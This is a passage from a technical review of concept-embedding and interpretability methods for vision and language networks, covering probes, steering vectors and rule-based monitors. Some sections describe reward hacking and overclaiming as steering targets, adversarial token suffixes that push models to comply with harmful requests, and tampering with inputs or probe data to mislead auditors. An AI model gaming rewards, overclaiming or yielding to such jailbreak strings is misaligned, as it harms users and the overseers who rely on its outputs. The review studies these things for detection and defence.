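Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain how a linear embedding can miss a concept. Suppose a network distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras, and its latent space is two-dimensional, with each animal at a different corner of a square. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can separate the classes. But if tigers and zebras are at opposite corners, no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Training doesn't prevent this arrangement, because the network never received labels for stripes.

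Their alternative requires only that nearby points tend to have the same concept label. A kernel κ(h, h′) measures how close two points are. A new point lies in the concept activation region if its average closeness to the examples with the concept exceeds its average closeness to the examples without it. This calculation uses every example for every new point, so in practice the researchers fit a support vector classifier, which finds a curved boundary and keeps only the examples needed to define it. The inputs are the same two sets as before, but the output is a region, which may consist of several separate pieces.

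They compared the two kinds of embedding on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The regions were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in late layers. Because the region classifier is more flexible than a linear one, its success is weaker evidence that the network itself represents the concept. However, with so few examples, the classifier still relies on the layer placing pictures with the same concept close together, and raw pixels rarely do that for a concept as specific as a beak.

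A region has no single direction, so the researchers score a class by the share of its examples that fall inside the region. For the birds, this score correlated at 0.86 with the share of each class that people had labelled with the concept, compared with 0.52 for the TCAV score. But the comparison favours regions, because their score ignores the second half of the network, g, and measures how often the concept accompanies the class, as the human labels do. The TCAV score is meant to measure the concept's effect on the output.

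Another of their experiments shows why a classifier trained on a hidden layer should be compared with one trained on the raw input. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men, and then looked inside it for the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. The grade was not among the inputs, yet a linear classifier on the last hidden layer identified each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network discovered the grading system implicitly. But doctors calculate the grade from two tissue scores that the network did receive, so some of this accuracy might come from the inputs alone.

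### One vector per image

A region has a sharp boundary, but concepts can overlap. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) therefore fit a separate vector to each image in the dataset and study how the vectors are distributed. They obtain each vector by optimising Net2Vec's weights on one image and its concept mask. They use single images because fitting one vector to even 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller variants of a concept.

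They then cluster the vectors by similarity. In several networks, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The average of each group can serve as a concept vector that marks that kind of car in new images. When the researchers clustered the vectors for several concepts together, some groups contained more than one concept. In one object detector, bicycles shared a group with motorcycles, and capybaras with bears. The researchers measure this mixing by purity, the share of a group that belongs to its most common concept. A group of eight cars and two trucks has a purity of 0.8. A vector that lies far from all the others for its concept may indicate a wrong label or an unusual picture.

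Each vector separates the concept only from the background of its own picture. For a cat on a sofa, it captures what distinguishes the cat from the sofa, which may be useless for telling cats from dogs. The researchers consider this context useful for debugging because it can expose a bias towards certain backgrounds. In a layer with 512 channels and only 196 positions, a weighted sum of the channels can reproduce almost any mask, so their claim that a linear model is too rigid to overfit a single image is doubtful. A good fit to one picture is therefore weak evidence, and it matters more whether vectors from different pictures of the same concept are similar.

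### Choosing the layer

Simple properties are easiest to find in early layers and complex ones in late layers. Bau and colleagues found mostly colour and texture detectors in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers, and more object and part detectors in the last. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers recognised colours accurately at every layer, but recognised objects and people more accurately in later layers.

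The grid also has to be fine enough to mark a concept's position. Fong and Vedaldi got worse masks from the last layers of GoogLeNet, which have a 7 by 7 grid, than from VGG16, where the grid was 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with the finer grid did better than VGG16. However, Schwalbe found body parts most reliably in late, coarse layers, although hands and feet remained difficult in the smaller networks.

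The best layer also depends on the embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the accuracy of their regions tended to rise with depth, whereas linear classifiers often lost accuracy in late layers. They attribute this loss to the late layers in their networks having fewer dimensions, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate examples. It is safest to fit the embedding at several layers and compare the results on new examples. For explaining an output, a late layer has the advantage that fewer steps remain between the concept and the prediction, even if an earlier layer gives a slightly better embedding.

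### Concept vectors in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. As with pictures, one can collect examples with and without a concept and fit a linear classifier to their activations. A simpler method, which requires no optimisation, is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a difference-in-means vector.

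Texts that differ only in the concept are hard to find, so Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had two language models write them. Each concept is paired with an opposite, such as "genuine goal pursuit" with "reward hacking" (collecting the reward for a task without achieving its goal), and a short description of the contrast. The choice of opposite can change the direction of the concept's vector. For each pair, the two language models wrote a shared setup, then two stories based on it, one for each side.

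The researchers did this for 1,036 pairs relevant to AI safety, in five languages and ten genres. They generated 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, or 2,072,000 in total, for about $500. They ran the stories through six models of eight to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each story, leaving out its first 50 tokens, and subtracted the average for the opposite from the average for the concept.

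They found that a vector can classify well even if a different sample of stories would have given a quite different direction. With only eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well. The probability that a vector correctly ranked two random stories, one from each side, was typically between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. Yet two vectors made from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. The instability with few stories matters if one wants to interpret the direction itself.

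The researchers then tested the vectors on text that had not been written for the purpose. They searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text, took the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of a pair, and had another language model judge whether the marked words expressed the concept. In each of the three model families, they found at least one confirmed example for all 1,036 pairs, and at least 64 for 920 to 953 pairs, depending on the family. Contrasts of style, such as formal and casual, produced the most examples, and specialised contrasts about computer code produced the fewest. Because the test counts only successful finds among the top results, it does not measure how often the vectors miss a concept or respond to something else. The claim that they "reliably" detect their concepts therefore goes further than this test supports. The researchers also caution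 that a high score may come from a related concept.

To test whether the vectors can change what a model writes, the researchers added them to the model's activations while it answered neutral questions, a technique called steering. The added vector was 10%, 25% or 50% as long as a typical activation vector in that layer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one rating is low. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average combined score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. In one example, a user asked Qwen to argue that it was better than similar systems. It offered to describe its capabilities and limitations when steered towards "intellectual honesty about limits", and called itself "the ultimate genius" when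 steered towards "overclaiming".

A further experiment compared concept vectors with random ones. The researchers appended strings of seemingly meaningless tokens to harmful requests, a known way of getting models to comply. These strings shifted the activations along safety-related directions, and the researchers steered the activations in the opposite directions. On a scale of how far a model complies with harmful requests, Qwen's average fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random vectors of the same strength lowered it to 0.377, so about a third of the reduction did not depend on the concepts. For Llama, the concept vectors lowered the average from 0.340 to 0.201, and random vectors barely changed it.

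## When a concept embedding misleads

If a concept embedding recognises new examples, the layer's activations contain something that tends to accompany the concept. This does not show that the vector represents the concept itself, or that the network uses the concept to compute its output. A vector for "horse" may respond mainly to grass, and even if it detects horses perfectly, g, the second half of the network, may not use that information.

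### Separation is easy in many dimensions

A straight line can separate the three corners of a triangle into any two groups. Similarly, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate d + 1 points however we label them, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. So 99 dimensions are enough to separate a hundred pictures under any labeling, and most layers have thousands.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier for each of 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. Each classifier learned from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. All 148 separated their training pictures perfectly, but their average accuracy on new pictures was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

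To find out how much of this accuracy depended on the objects, the researchers trained a second set of classifiers on pictures without them. For horses, they ran the original classifier on pictures without horses and collected 50 false positives. They then trained a new classifier to tell these from ordinary pictures without horses, and tested it on pictures of horses. Across all the concepts, such classifiers reached 74% accuracy. Their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the originals, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms.

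The researchers conclude that much of the original accuracy came from spurious correlations, which they define as features that help to predict a concept but are not necessary for it. This broad definition covers a horse's brown coat as well as the grass behind it. Some similarity between the two vectors was inevitable, because the researchers used the first classifier to choose the second one's examples. Still, a score of 81% is weak evidence that a vector represents horses if a classifier trained without any images of horses can score 74%.

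The researchers therefore propose other measures. "Hard accuracy" is the accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they replaced with random images that do not contain the concept. A linear classifier's score is a sum of contributions from each position in the picture, and the segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that lie inside the object's outline.

| How the vector was obtained | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
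|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Difference in means | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Fitted to object masks | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Linear classifier, one weight per channel | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Difference in means, one weight per channel | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| Fitted to object masks, one weight per channel | 73% | 61% | 23% |

The ordinary classifiers did little better than guessing on images with new backgrounds. Vectors fitted to masks, as in Net2Vec, lost much less accuracy, but they started from a lower accuracy. Using one weight per channel, rather than one for every position, raised accuracy on both the original and new backgrounds for every method. However, pasted pictures look unnatural and the network may process them badly, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to the vectors.

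Another measure is how little a vector's score changes when one flips a picture, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces its background. It is less useful, because all the methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 and a random vector would too. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular change in the activations, so the change barely affects the vector's score.

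Maps of the contributions can show what a vector responds to. The "car" vector relied partly on stretches of road, and the "building" vector on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Users can subtract an unwanted component from the vector once they have found it. The researchers did this with the false-positive vector for "car", and synthetic images made to match the remaining vector showed far less road and vegetation.

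The vectors were still of some use. A small step along the "dog" vector raised the network's scores for dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with about half for most unrelated classes. In several late layers this difference largely disappeared. The researchers suspect that the vectors in those layers represent the concept badly even though they separate the pictures well. The layer with the most accurate classifier may therefore be a poor choice for explaining an output.

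### The direction that separates and the direction of the concept

Even without any spurious correlation in the examples, the vector that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The concept adds a signal s to the first one, and an unrelated property, such as the brightness of the picture, adds the same amount d to both. The activations are then

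(s + d, d).

Let the two activations be s + d and d, where s is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and d is either 2 or −2. Pictures with the concept give (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and pictures without it give (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The first activation alone cannot separate the groups, because the value 2 for a picture without the concept lies between −1 and 3. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes d and leaves s, so the best separating vector is (1, −1). But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first activation, for example from (2, 2) to (3, 2), which is a step along (1, 0). The angle between the two vectors is 45 degrees, a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

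The weight of −1 helps detect the concept because it cancels the brightness, but it can mislead us when we use the vector to measure the concept's effect on the output. Suppose g uses only the second activation and increases with it. Adding the concept then leaves the output unchanged, but a step along (1, −1) lowers it, so we would wrongly conclude that the concept counts against the class.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, correct this by reversing the regression. A linear classifier predicts the label from the activations. They instead predict each activation from the label,

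h(x) ≈ t·p + b,

where t is the label, b is a constant vector and p is the "pattern", the vector they use for the concept. With yes-or-no labels, p points in the same direction as the difference-in-means vector. In the example, the average is (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

The researchers tested this on pictures in which they could add or remove the concept. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed the parts of computer-generated birds. The difference between the activations for the two versions of a picture was the true direction. The patterns were closer to this direction than the classifier vectors were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and for all three kinds of picture. The classifier vectors separated the examples better, as expected. Rescaling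 the activations before fitting brought the classifier vectors closer to the true direction, but not as close as the patterns.

The correction works only if the distracting property averages out between the two groups. If most of the pictures with the concept are also bright, the difference in means includes brightness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a feature in 99 of 100 positive examples will dominate the average, whereas a classifier can adjust to the exception. In their experiments, difference-in-means vectors had the lowest hard accuracy and did not become more accurate with more training pictures. This does not contradict Pahde and colleagues, because hard accuracy measures detection, and the pattern is meant to give the concept's direction. But the patterns also had low segmentation scores, so their advantage is less certain for ordinary photographs, where particular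 objects tend to appear against particular backgrounds, than for timestamps that researchers added themselves.

### One concept, two probe datasets

Different sets of example pictures can give very different vectors for the same concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. From each set, they fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two sets combined. The vectors recognised their concepts well, on average ranking a random picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

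Other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. When the researchers used Network Dissection to label 123 channels with each dataset, 60 received very different labels. One channel was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers also fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each picture. For "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

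The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. This probably explains part of the difference, but vectors can also differ by chance, as they did when Scherbakov and colleagues learned them from small samples of stories. To separate the two causes, one can split a single dataset in half and compare the vectors learned from each half. If vectors from different datasets are less similar than those from the two halves, only that extra difference would be due to the datasets' content.

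Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, because they found that many concepts in explanations were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom", for example, used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably does not identify a bathroom by first finding the bathtub.

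However, the comparison was uneven. The researchers measured accuracy on the scene classes with a network trained to recognise scenes, but for the concepts they fitted a linear model to the activations of another network, which had learned a different task. A network trained to find bathtubs might recognise them more easily. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation, but it does not prove the explanation wrong.

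### Background bias

Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures can show that an embedding depends on the background, but not why. The cause may be the probe dataset. If all its cows stand in pastures, the embedding can learn to detect pasture. The cause may also be the network, which may represent cows less clearly outside pastures.

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two by also changing the backgrounds of the training pictures. They studied more than 50 concepts in seven networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and object detectors. They made new pictures by cutting out the object along its mask and pasting it onto either a photograph of a random scene, a patchwork of eight pieces of scenery, or a background made by an image generator. They fitted Net2Vec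 embeddings and also averaged vectors fitted to single images.

They first tested embeddings learned from unaltered pictures on objects pasted into ten kinds of scene. In front of machinery, the Net2Vec masks for boats had an IoU 38% below their average over all scenes, while on open land it was 21% above. Machinery was difficult for nearly every concept, perhaps because of its busy texture, so the lower IoU there may not be evidence of bias. Other differences depended on the concept. Cats were easier to mark indoors, while horses and cows were harder.

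The researchers single out roads as a dangerous case because an automated car has to recognise animals there, but their figures only weakly support this warning. With Net2Vec, the IoU on roads was 0.9% lower for red foxes, 2.2% lower for elephants, 0.1% lower for horses and slightly higher for cows. The losses were much larger for street signs (9.7%) and boats (10.9%).

They then trained new embeddings on pictures with changed backgrounds. If a bias disappears after this training, it came from the probe dataset. A bias that remains may come from the network, although the new background may simply be harder or the pasting may have left visible edges. The new embeddings did better than the old ones on test pictures with random backgrounds, and lost little or nothing on the original pictures. The improvements were consistently large for some concepts, including cows, dogs and dining tables,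 which suggests that their original examples were biased.

This remedy needed only one new background for each training picture, and plain scene photographs worked about as well as the patchwork. The pasted scenes may contain the concept, however. Most indoor photographs include a chair, for example. The researchers tried to prevent this by discarding photographs for which an image classifier had the concept among its five best guesses. They did not test whether the remaining biases correspond to mistakes by the networks, so an embedding that fails on pictures with machinery in the background is not yet evidence that the network would fail on them too.

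### Concepts in a few tokens

Transformers, the design behind most language models and many newer image models, process an input as a list of tokens. In a picture, each token stands for a small patch. We can score every token by how strongly its activations point along a concept vector, but these scores are often unreliable. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car's wing mirror. The patches showing the dog scored high for "animal" but also fairly high for "person", although the picture contained no person.

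One study measured such scores in a version of Llama that handles both images and text, and in two other models. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the cutoff for the top 2% of tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that cutoff, so the reliable evidence was concentrated in a few very high scores.

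A good way to detect a concept is therefore to compare only the highest token score with a threshold. The researchers measured detection by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of detections that are correct and the share of occurrences that are found. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the highest token gave an F1 score of 0.83. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.67, and asking the model directly whether the concept was present gave 0.69. On passages labelled for emotions, the highest token gave 0.45, against 0.35 for the best alternative. Using the maximum is not a new idea, but the experiments also show that only a few tokens are needed. Detection was usually best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold, because a lower threshold produced too many false alarms.

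The researchers explain the pattern through attention, the operation by which tokens in a transformer exchange information. Some of the units that perform it, called attention heads, respond to a concept's direction and add more of the same direction to the activations. In a simplified model of such a head, the gap between two tokens' scores grows from one layer to the next by the factor

1 + λγV,

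where γ measures how strongly the head responds to the concept, λ how strongly it adds to it, and V how much the scores vary among the tokens it attends to. If λγV is 0.5, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 3. When a few tokens already score far above the rest, the gaps between the highest scores grow fastest. The theory does not explain how these few tokens get their initial lead.

Averaging activations over a whole picture or text can make a concept look weak or absent even when a few tokens signal it clearly. This problem may not affect every kind of vector. Researchers detected concepts from sparse autoencoders about equally well with a small or a large share of the tokens, probably because training a sparse autoencoder already favours a few strong activations.

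### From detecting to steering

If a model uses a direction, adding that direction to its activations should change the output in the expected way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older language model. For each behaviour, he took 250 questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. He computed a difference-in-means vector from the activations for the two answers, then added it to the activations while the model answered 500 other questions.

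On average, the vectors made the desired answers more likely, but they had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. An average steering score, like those Scherbakov and colleagues report, can hide such failures.

Braun found that steering worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were far apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, but a linear classifier could find another direction that separated them almost completely.

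Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the classifier. Each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, so the classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly whether or not the model represents the behaviour. This may therefore not be a clear case of a concept that one can detect but not control. The distance between the groups may be more informative, since even along the classifier's direction it was larger for behaviours that were easier to steer.

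The thesis also gives a reason not to read too much into low cosine similarities. Braun made vectors for the same behaviours with seven styles of prompt, such as adding an instruction or five worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors from different styles ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well on average and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Their effects agreed much less on individual questions. The vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues learned from ADE20k and Pascal may also have more similar effects than their directions suggest.

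### When the classifier misses a concept

Failing to find a concept doesn't prove that the network lacks it. In the bird comparison cited by Poeta and colleagues, linear models trained on an ordinary network's activations identified concepts with 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network trained on the concepts. The ordinary network may never have learned some of the concepts, or it may have represented them in a form that a linear model cannot detect.

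The 91% does not show that the network had learned most of the concepts. Beak shape and wing pattern hardly vary within a species, so a linear model that can identify the species from the activations can predict these attributes even if the network does not detect them. A better test would use birds that differ from the rest of their species in these attributes, or photographs edited to change only the beak. Concept-trained networks have higher accuracy, but their units may still encode information beyond their named concepts, a related problem called concept leakage.

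### Altering the input to change the explanation

An attacker can also mislead users by exploiting the difference between what an embedding detects and what the network uses. The concept score depends on w·h(x) and the prediction on g(h(x)), and some changes in the activations affect the score much more than the prediction. The attacker can therefore alter an input, sometimes imperceptibly, so that the explanation changes but the prediction stays the same. For example, the score for "hooked beak" might fall from high to low while a bird classifier still outputs "parrot". Heatmaps can be manipulated in the same way.

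An attacker can also change the concept vector by tampering with the example pictures in the probe dataset, without touching the network. An unchanged prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is sound. This matters most when whoever supplies the inputs or the examples has an interest in what the explanation shows, as a company might when an auditor examines its model.

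## Verifying a network against rules about concepts

Safety requirements for a pedestrian detector concern heads, limbs, people and the things that hide them. An engineer might require that the detector still report a person when a parked car covers everything but the head and one arm. Nobody can check this directly on an ordinary network, because its input is a grid of pixels, its output is a list of boxes labelled "person" or "car", and the numbers in between have no labels. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues point out in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) that existing verification methods mostly deal with properties stated in pixels, such as whether the output stays the same under small changes to the picture. Concept embeddings let one express a rule such as "arms belong to people" in numbers that one can compute for any picture.

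People use "verification" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a simple model can decode a concept from the network's activations, for example by predicting "arm" for new pictures. A stronger claim is that a rule holds on tested data, for example that in 5,000 photographs the detector reported a person wherever the embedding indicated an arm. The strongest is that the rule provably holds for every input in some region, including untested ones.

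Even a proof depends on the concept detector. If the embedding for "arm" also responds to branches, a mathematically sound proof about "arms" is about both arms and branches.

### Comparing body parts and body sizes

Once a concept is decodable, its vector can be used for some simple checks. In 2021, Schwalbe ran two on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and on Mask R-CNN, a larger network that detects objects. She fitted vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes, and first checked whether related parts had similar vectors. No cosine similarity was negative, hands were closest to arms and feet to legs, and eyes differed most from the other parts.

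This agrees with common sense, but it is partly a result of how the labels were made. Schwalbe drew her masks from annotated body joints, with a dot at the wrist for a "hand" and a line along the arm's joints for an "arm", so the two overlapped. Two vectors trained to detect overlapping pixels would probably be similar in any network.

The other check matters more for safety, because distant pedestrians look small and a network that represents small limbs poorly might overlook them. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between joints, assuming a real height of 1.70 metres, and sorted the people into far, middle and close. Embeddings trained on all sizes worked about equally well on each group, after allowing for the fact that errors on small objects lower intersection over union (IoU) more. In AlexNet and VGG16, she also trained embeddings on one size at a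 time. Some of these did worse than the general embedding, trained on all sizes, even on their own size. In the best layers, the single-size vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the general one, and the "far" vectors deviated most. She concluded that the representations were mostly independent of size.

The conclusion is plausible for the sizes she tested. However, she discarded very small people, who may matter most to a car at speed, and the allowance for IoU could mask a moderate bias against distant people. A faulty embedding could also distort the result in either direction. If it fits small limbs badly, the network appears biased when it is not. If it responds to whole bodies instead of limbs, it may look independent of size without having found a limb. The check also leaves out g, the second half of the network, so a detector could represent a distant leg well and still not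 output a box around the person.

### Scoring a rule in fuzzy logic

Testing a rule requires connecting the concepts to the network's output. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) did this for the rule that body parts belong to a person. They attached embeddings for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle to two unchanged detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Each embedding outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. They turned the detector's boxes into a similar map by giving each pixel inside a "person" box the detector's confidence in that box.

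Fuzzy logic treats such numbers as degrees of truth. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the statement "if A, then B" has the truth value

min(1, 1 − a + b),

where a and b are the truth values of A and B. Take the rule "if a head is visible, a person is detected" (heads were not among the parts the researchers tested). Suppose that at some pixel "a head is visible" has the value 0.9 and "a person is detected" only 0.3. The rule's value is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. The monitor subtracts this from 1 to get an alarm value of 0.6, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so it raises an alarm.

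Other logics define the implication differently. Product logic can use 1 − a + ab, and Gödel logic can use the larger of 1 − a and b. Boolean logic requires rounding both values to 0 or 1 first.

| Head visible | Person detected | Boolean | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

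In the middle row, both the head and the person are uncertain. Boolean logic still treats this as a complete breach of the rule, while Łukasiewicz logic treats it as a very slight one. The bottom row is a typical patch of background. An alternative definition of the Product implication, b/a capped at 1, would give only 0.5 there, although there is almost certainly no head. The researchers found that implications of this kind caused many false alarms and stopped using them.

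To score a whole picture, they averaged the alarm values within each 33-by-33-pixel window, roughly the height of a head in their data, and took the highest average. They counted the detector as failing on a picture if about half the pixels in any window belonged to a person it had missed.

No logic was best on every measure. At the untuned threshold of 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic with calibrated embeddings had the highest F1 score, 0.59 for EfficientDet and 0.30 for Mask R-CNN, compared with 0.42 and 0.15 for Boolean logic. (Calibration adjusts the embeddings so that, for example, about 80% of the pixels with a value of 0.8 show the concept.) With the best threshold for each version, the advantage nearly vanished, with scores of 0.755 and 0.749 for EfficientDet. Product logic did about as well as Łukasiewicz logic at ranking faulty pictures above sound ones. Fuzzy logic is therefore most useful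 when there is no data for tuning the threshold.

The monitor was of limited use as a warning system for Mask R-CNN, the better detector. The researchers report that 27.7% of the test pictures contained a failure. If this figure refers to Mask R-CNN, raising an alarm on every picture would have given an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the best monitor. The monitor was more useful for EfficientDet. With a strict threshold, it found at least a tenth of the faulty pictures, and 95% of its alarms were correct.

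Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the converse rule, that every detected person should have a body part, to catch boxes drawn around things that are not people. For Mask R-CNN, a false box received a higher alarm value than a correct one about 93% of the time. But only 1.6% of the boxes were false, so any threshold that caught many of them would also have flagged more correct boxes than false ones, and the best F1 score was 0.25.

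Averaging the rule's truth value over all pixels gives a single consistency score for a network. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994, depending on the logic, and EfficientDet between 0.975 and 0.988. This order is expected given their accuracy. The scores are high mainly because the rule is automatically true wherever there is no body part, which is most of the picture.

The pictures with the most severe rule violations may be more useful than the scores. In these pictures, the researchers found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object in front split the visible body into separate parts. Mask R-CNN also seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. Developers can respond to such findings by adding similar pictures to the training data.

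If an embedding finds an arm in a tree, the monitor raises a false alarm. If it misses a real arm, the "if" part of the rule is false, so the rule counts as satisfied and the monitor raises no alarm. These errors were common, since the embeddings' IoU ranged from 0.06 for ankles in EfficientDet to 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN. The coarse masks also spilled over the edges of people and caused alarms there. Missed limbs are more worrying than false alarms because the embeddings and the detector use the same activations. If those activations contain hardly any trace of a person, the detector misses the person and the embeddings miss the limbs, so the monitor doesn't flag the detector's mistake.

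### Learning rules that imitate a network

The monitor requires someone to write the rule, whereas inductive logic programming learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, used it to describe three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50. They had trained these on their Picasso dataset to tell ordinary faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. A logical rule can express that the nose must be above the mouth, while a heatmap can only mark where they are.

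The researchers first fitted embeddings for eyes, nose and mouth and reduced each detected part to the centre of its mask. From the centres they derived statements such as "part A is a nose" and "part A is above part B". They did this for 100 pictures, 50 that the network had classified as faces (positive) and 50 that it had not (negative), choosing those closest to its decision boundary. The program Aleph then picked one positive picture, wrote the most specific rule that covered it, and generalised the rule by dropping conditions while avoiding the negative pictures. It removed the pictures that the rule covered and repeated the process until no positive ones remained.

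For VGG16, the result was a single rule: a picture shows a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some third part is above the nose. On 1,998 test pictures, the rule gave the same answer as the network 99.6% of the time. The agreement was 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three networks classified more than 99% of the test pictures correctly. Any rule that also classified nearly all the pictures correctly would agree with the networks on nearly all of them, however the networks reached their answers. Pictures on which the rule and the correct label differ would be more informative. For example, the VGG16 rule, as worded, accepts a face with one eye in the usual place and the other on its chin. The dataset contains no such picture, because it only swaps the parts of a face among their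 usual positions, so we can't infer from high agreement on it whether VGG16 would accept such a face too.

The method tolerates imprecise masks because it uses only their centres. But it treats anything not stated as false, so if an embedding misses a nose, the program learns as if the picture had none. If an embedding confused noses with mouths, the resulting rule could imitate the network well but name the wrong part. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their concepts were complete. For example, if a network relied on the visible edges of the pasted parts, no rule about eyes and noses could reveal it.

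### Proving a rule for a region of activations

Everything so far rests on test pictures. Mangal and colleagues attempted actual proofs. They designed a specification language, Con_spec, with two basic statements about a picture: that the network predicts a certain class, and that one concept is more strongly present than another. Users can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". One specification is

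predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which requires that whenever the network predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears.

The researchers defined "more strongly present" using CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into the same space. For each concept, they wrote several dozen captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged CLIP's encodings of them into one vector q. They wanted to check ResNet18, an image classifier, so they also had to translate its activations h(x) for a picture x into CLIP's space. They fitted a matrix M and a vector d so that M·h(x) + d came as close as possible to CLIP's own encoding of x. The strength of a concept in x is the cosine similarity between M·h(x) + d and q.

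A solver tries to prove the specification by searching for a counterexample, here a set of activations for which ResNet18 predicts "truck" but ears are at least as strong as wheels. If it can show that none exists in a region, the specification holds throughout that region. The search is easy in this case because both conditions are linear in the activations. The second half of ResNet18, g, is a single weighted sum per class, so the condition "predicts truck" is linear. Comparing the two concepts is also linear, because both cosine similarities are divided by the length of the same vector, which cancels out. The solver needed a few seconds at most.

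The difficulty was choosing the region. Ideally, it would contain the activations of all realistic pictures of trucks and nothing else, but no one knows how to describe that set. The researchers instead collected pictures that ResNet18 classified as trucks, recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 activations, and used the box of all combinations within those limits. This box contains many combinations that no picture would produce.

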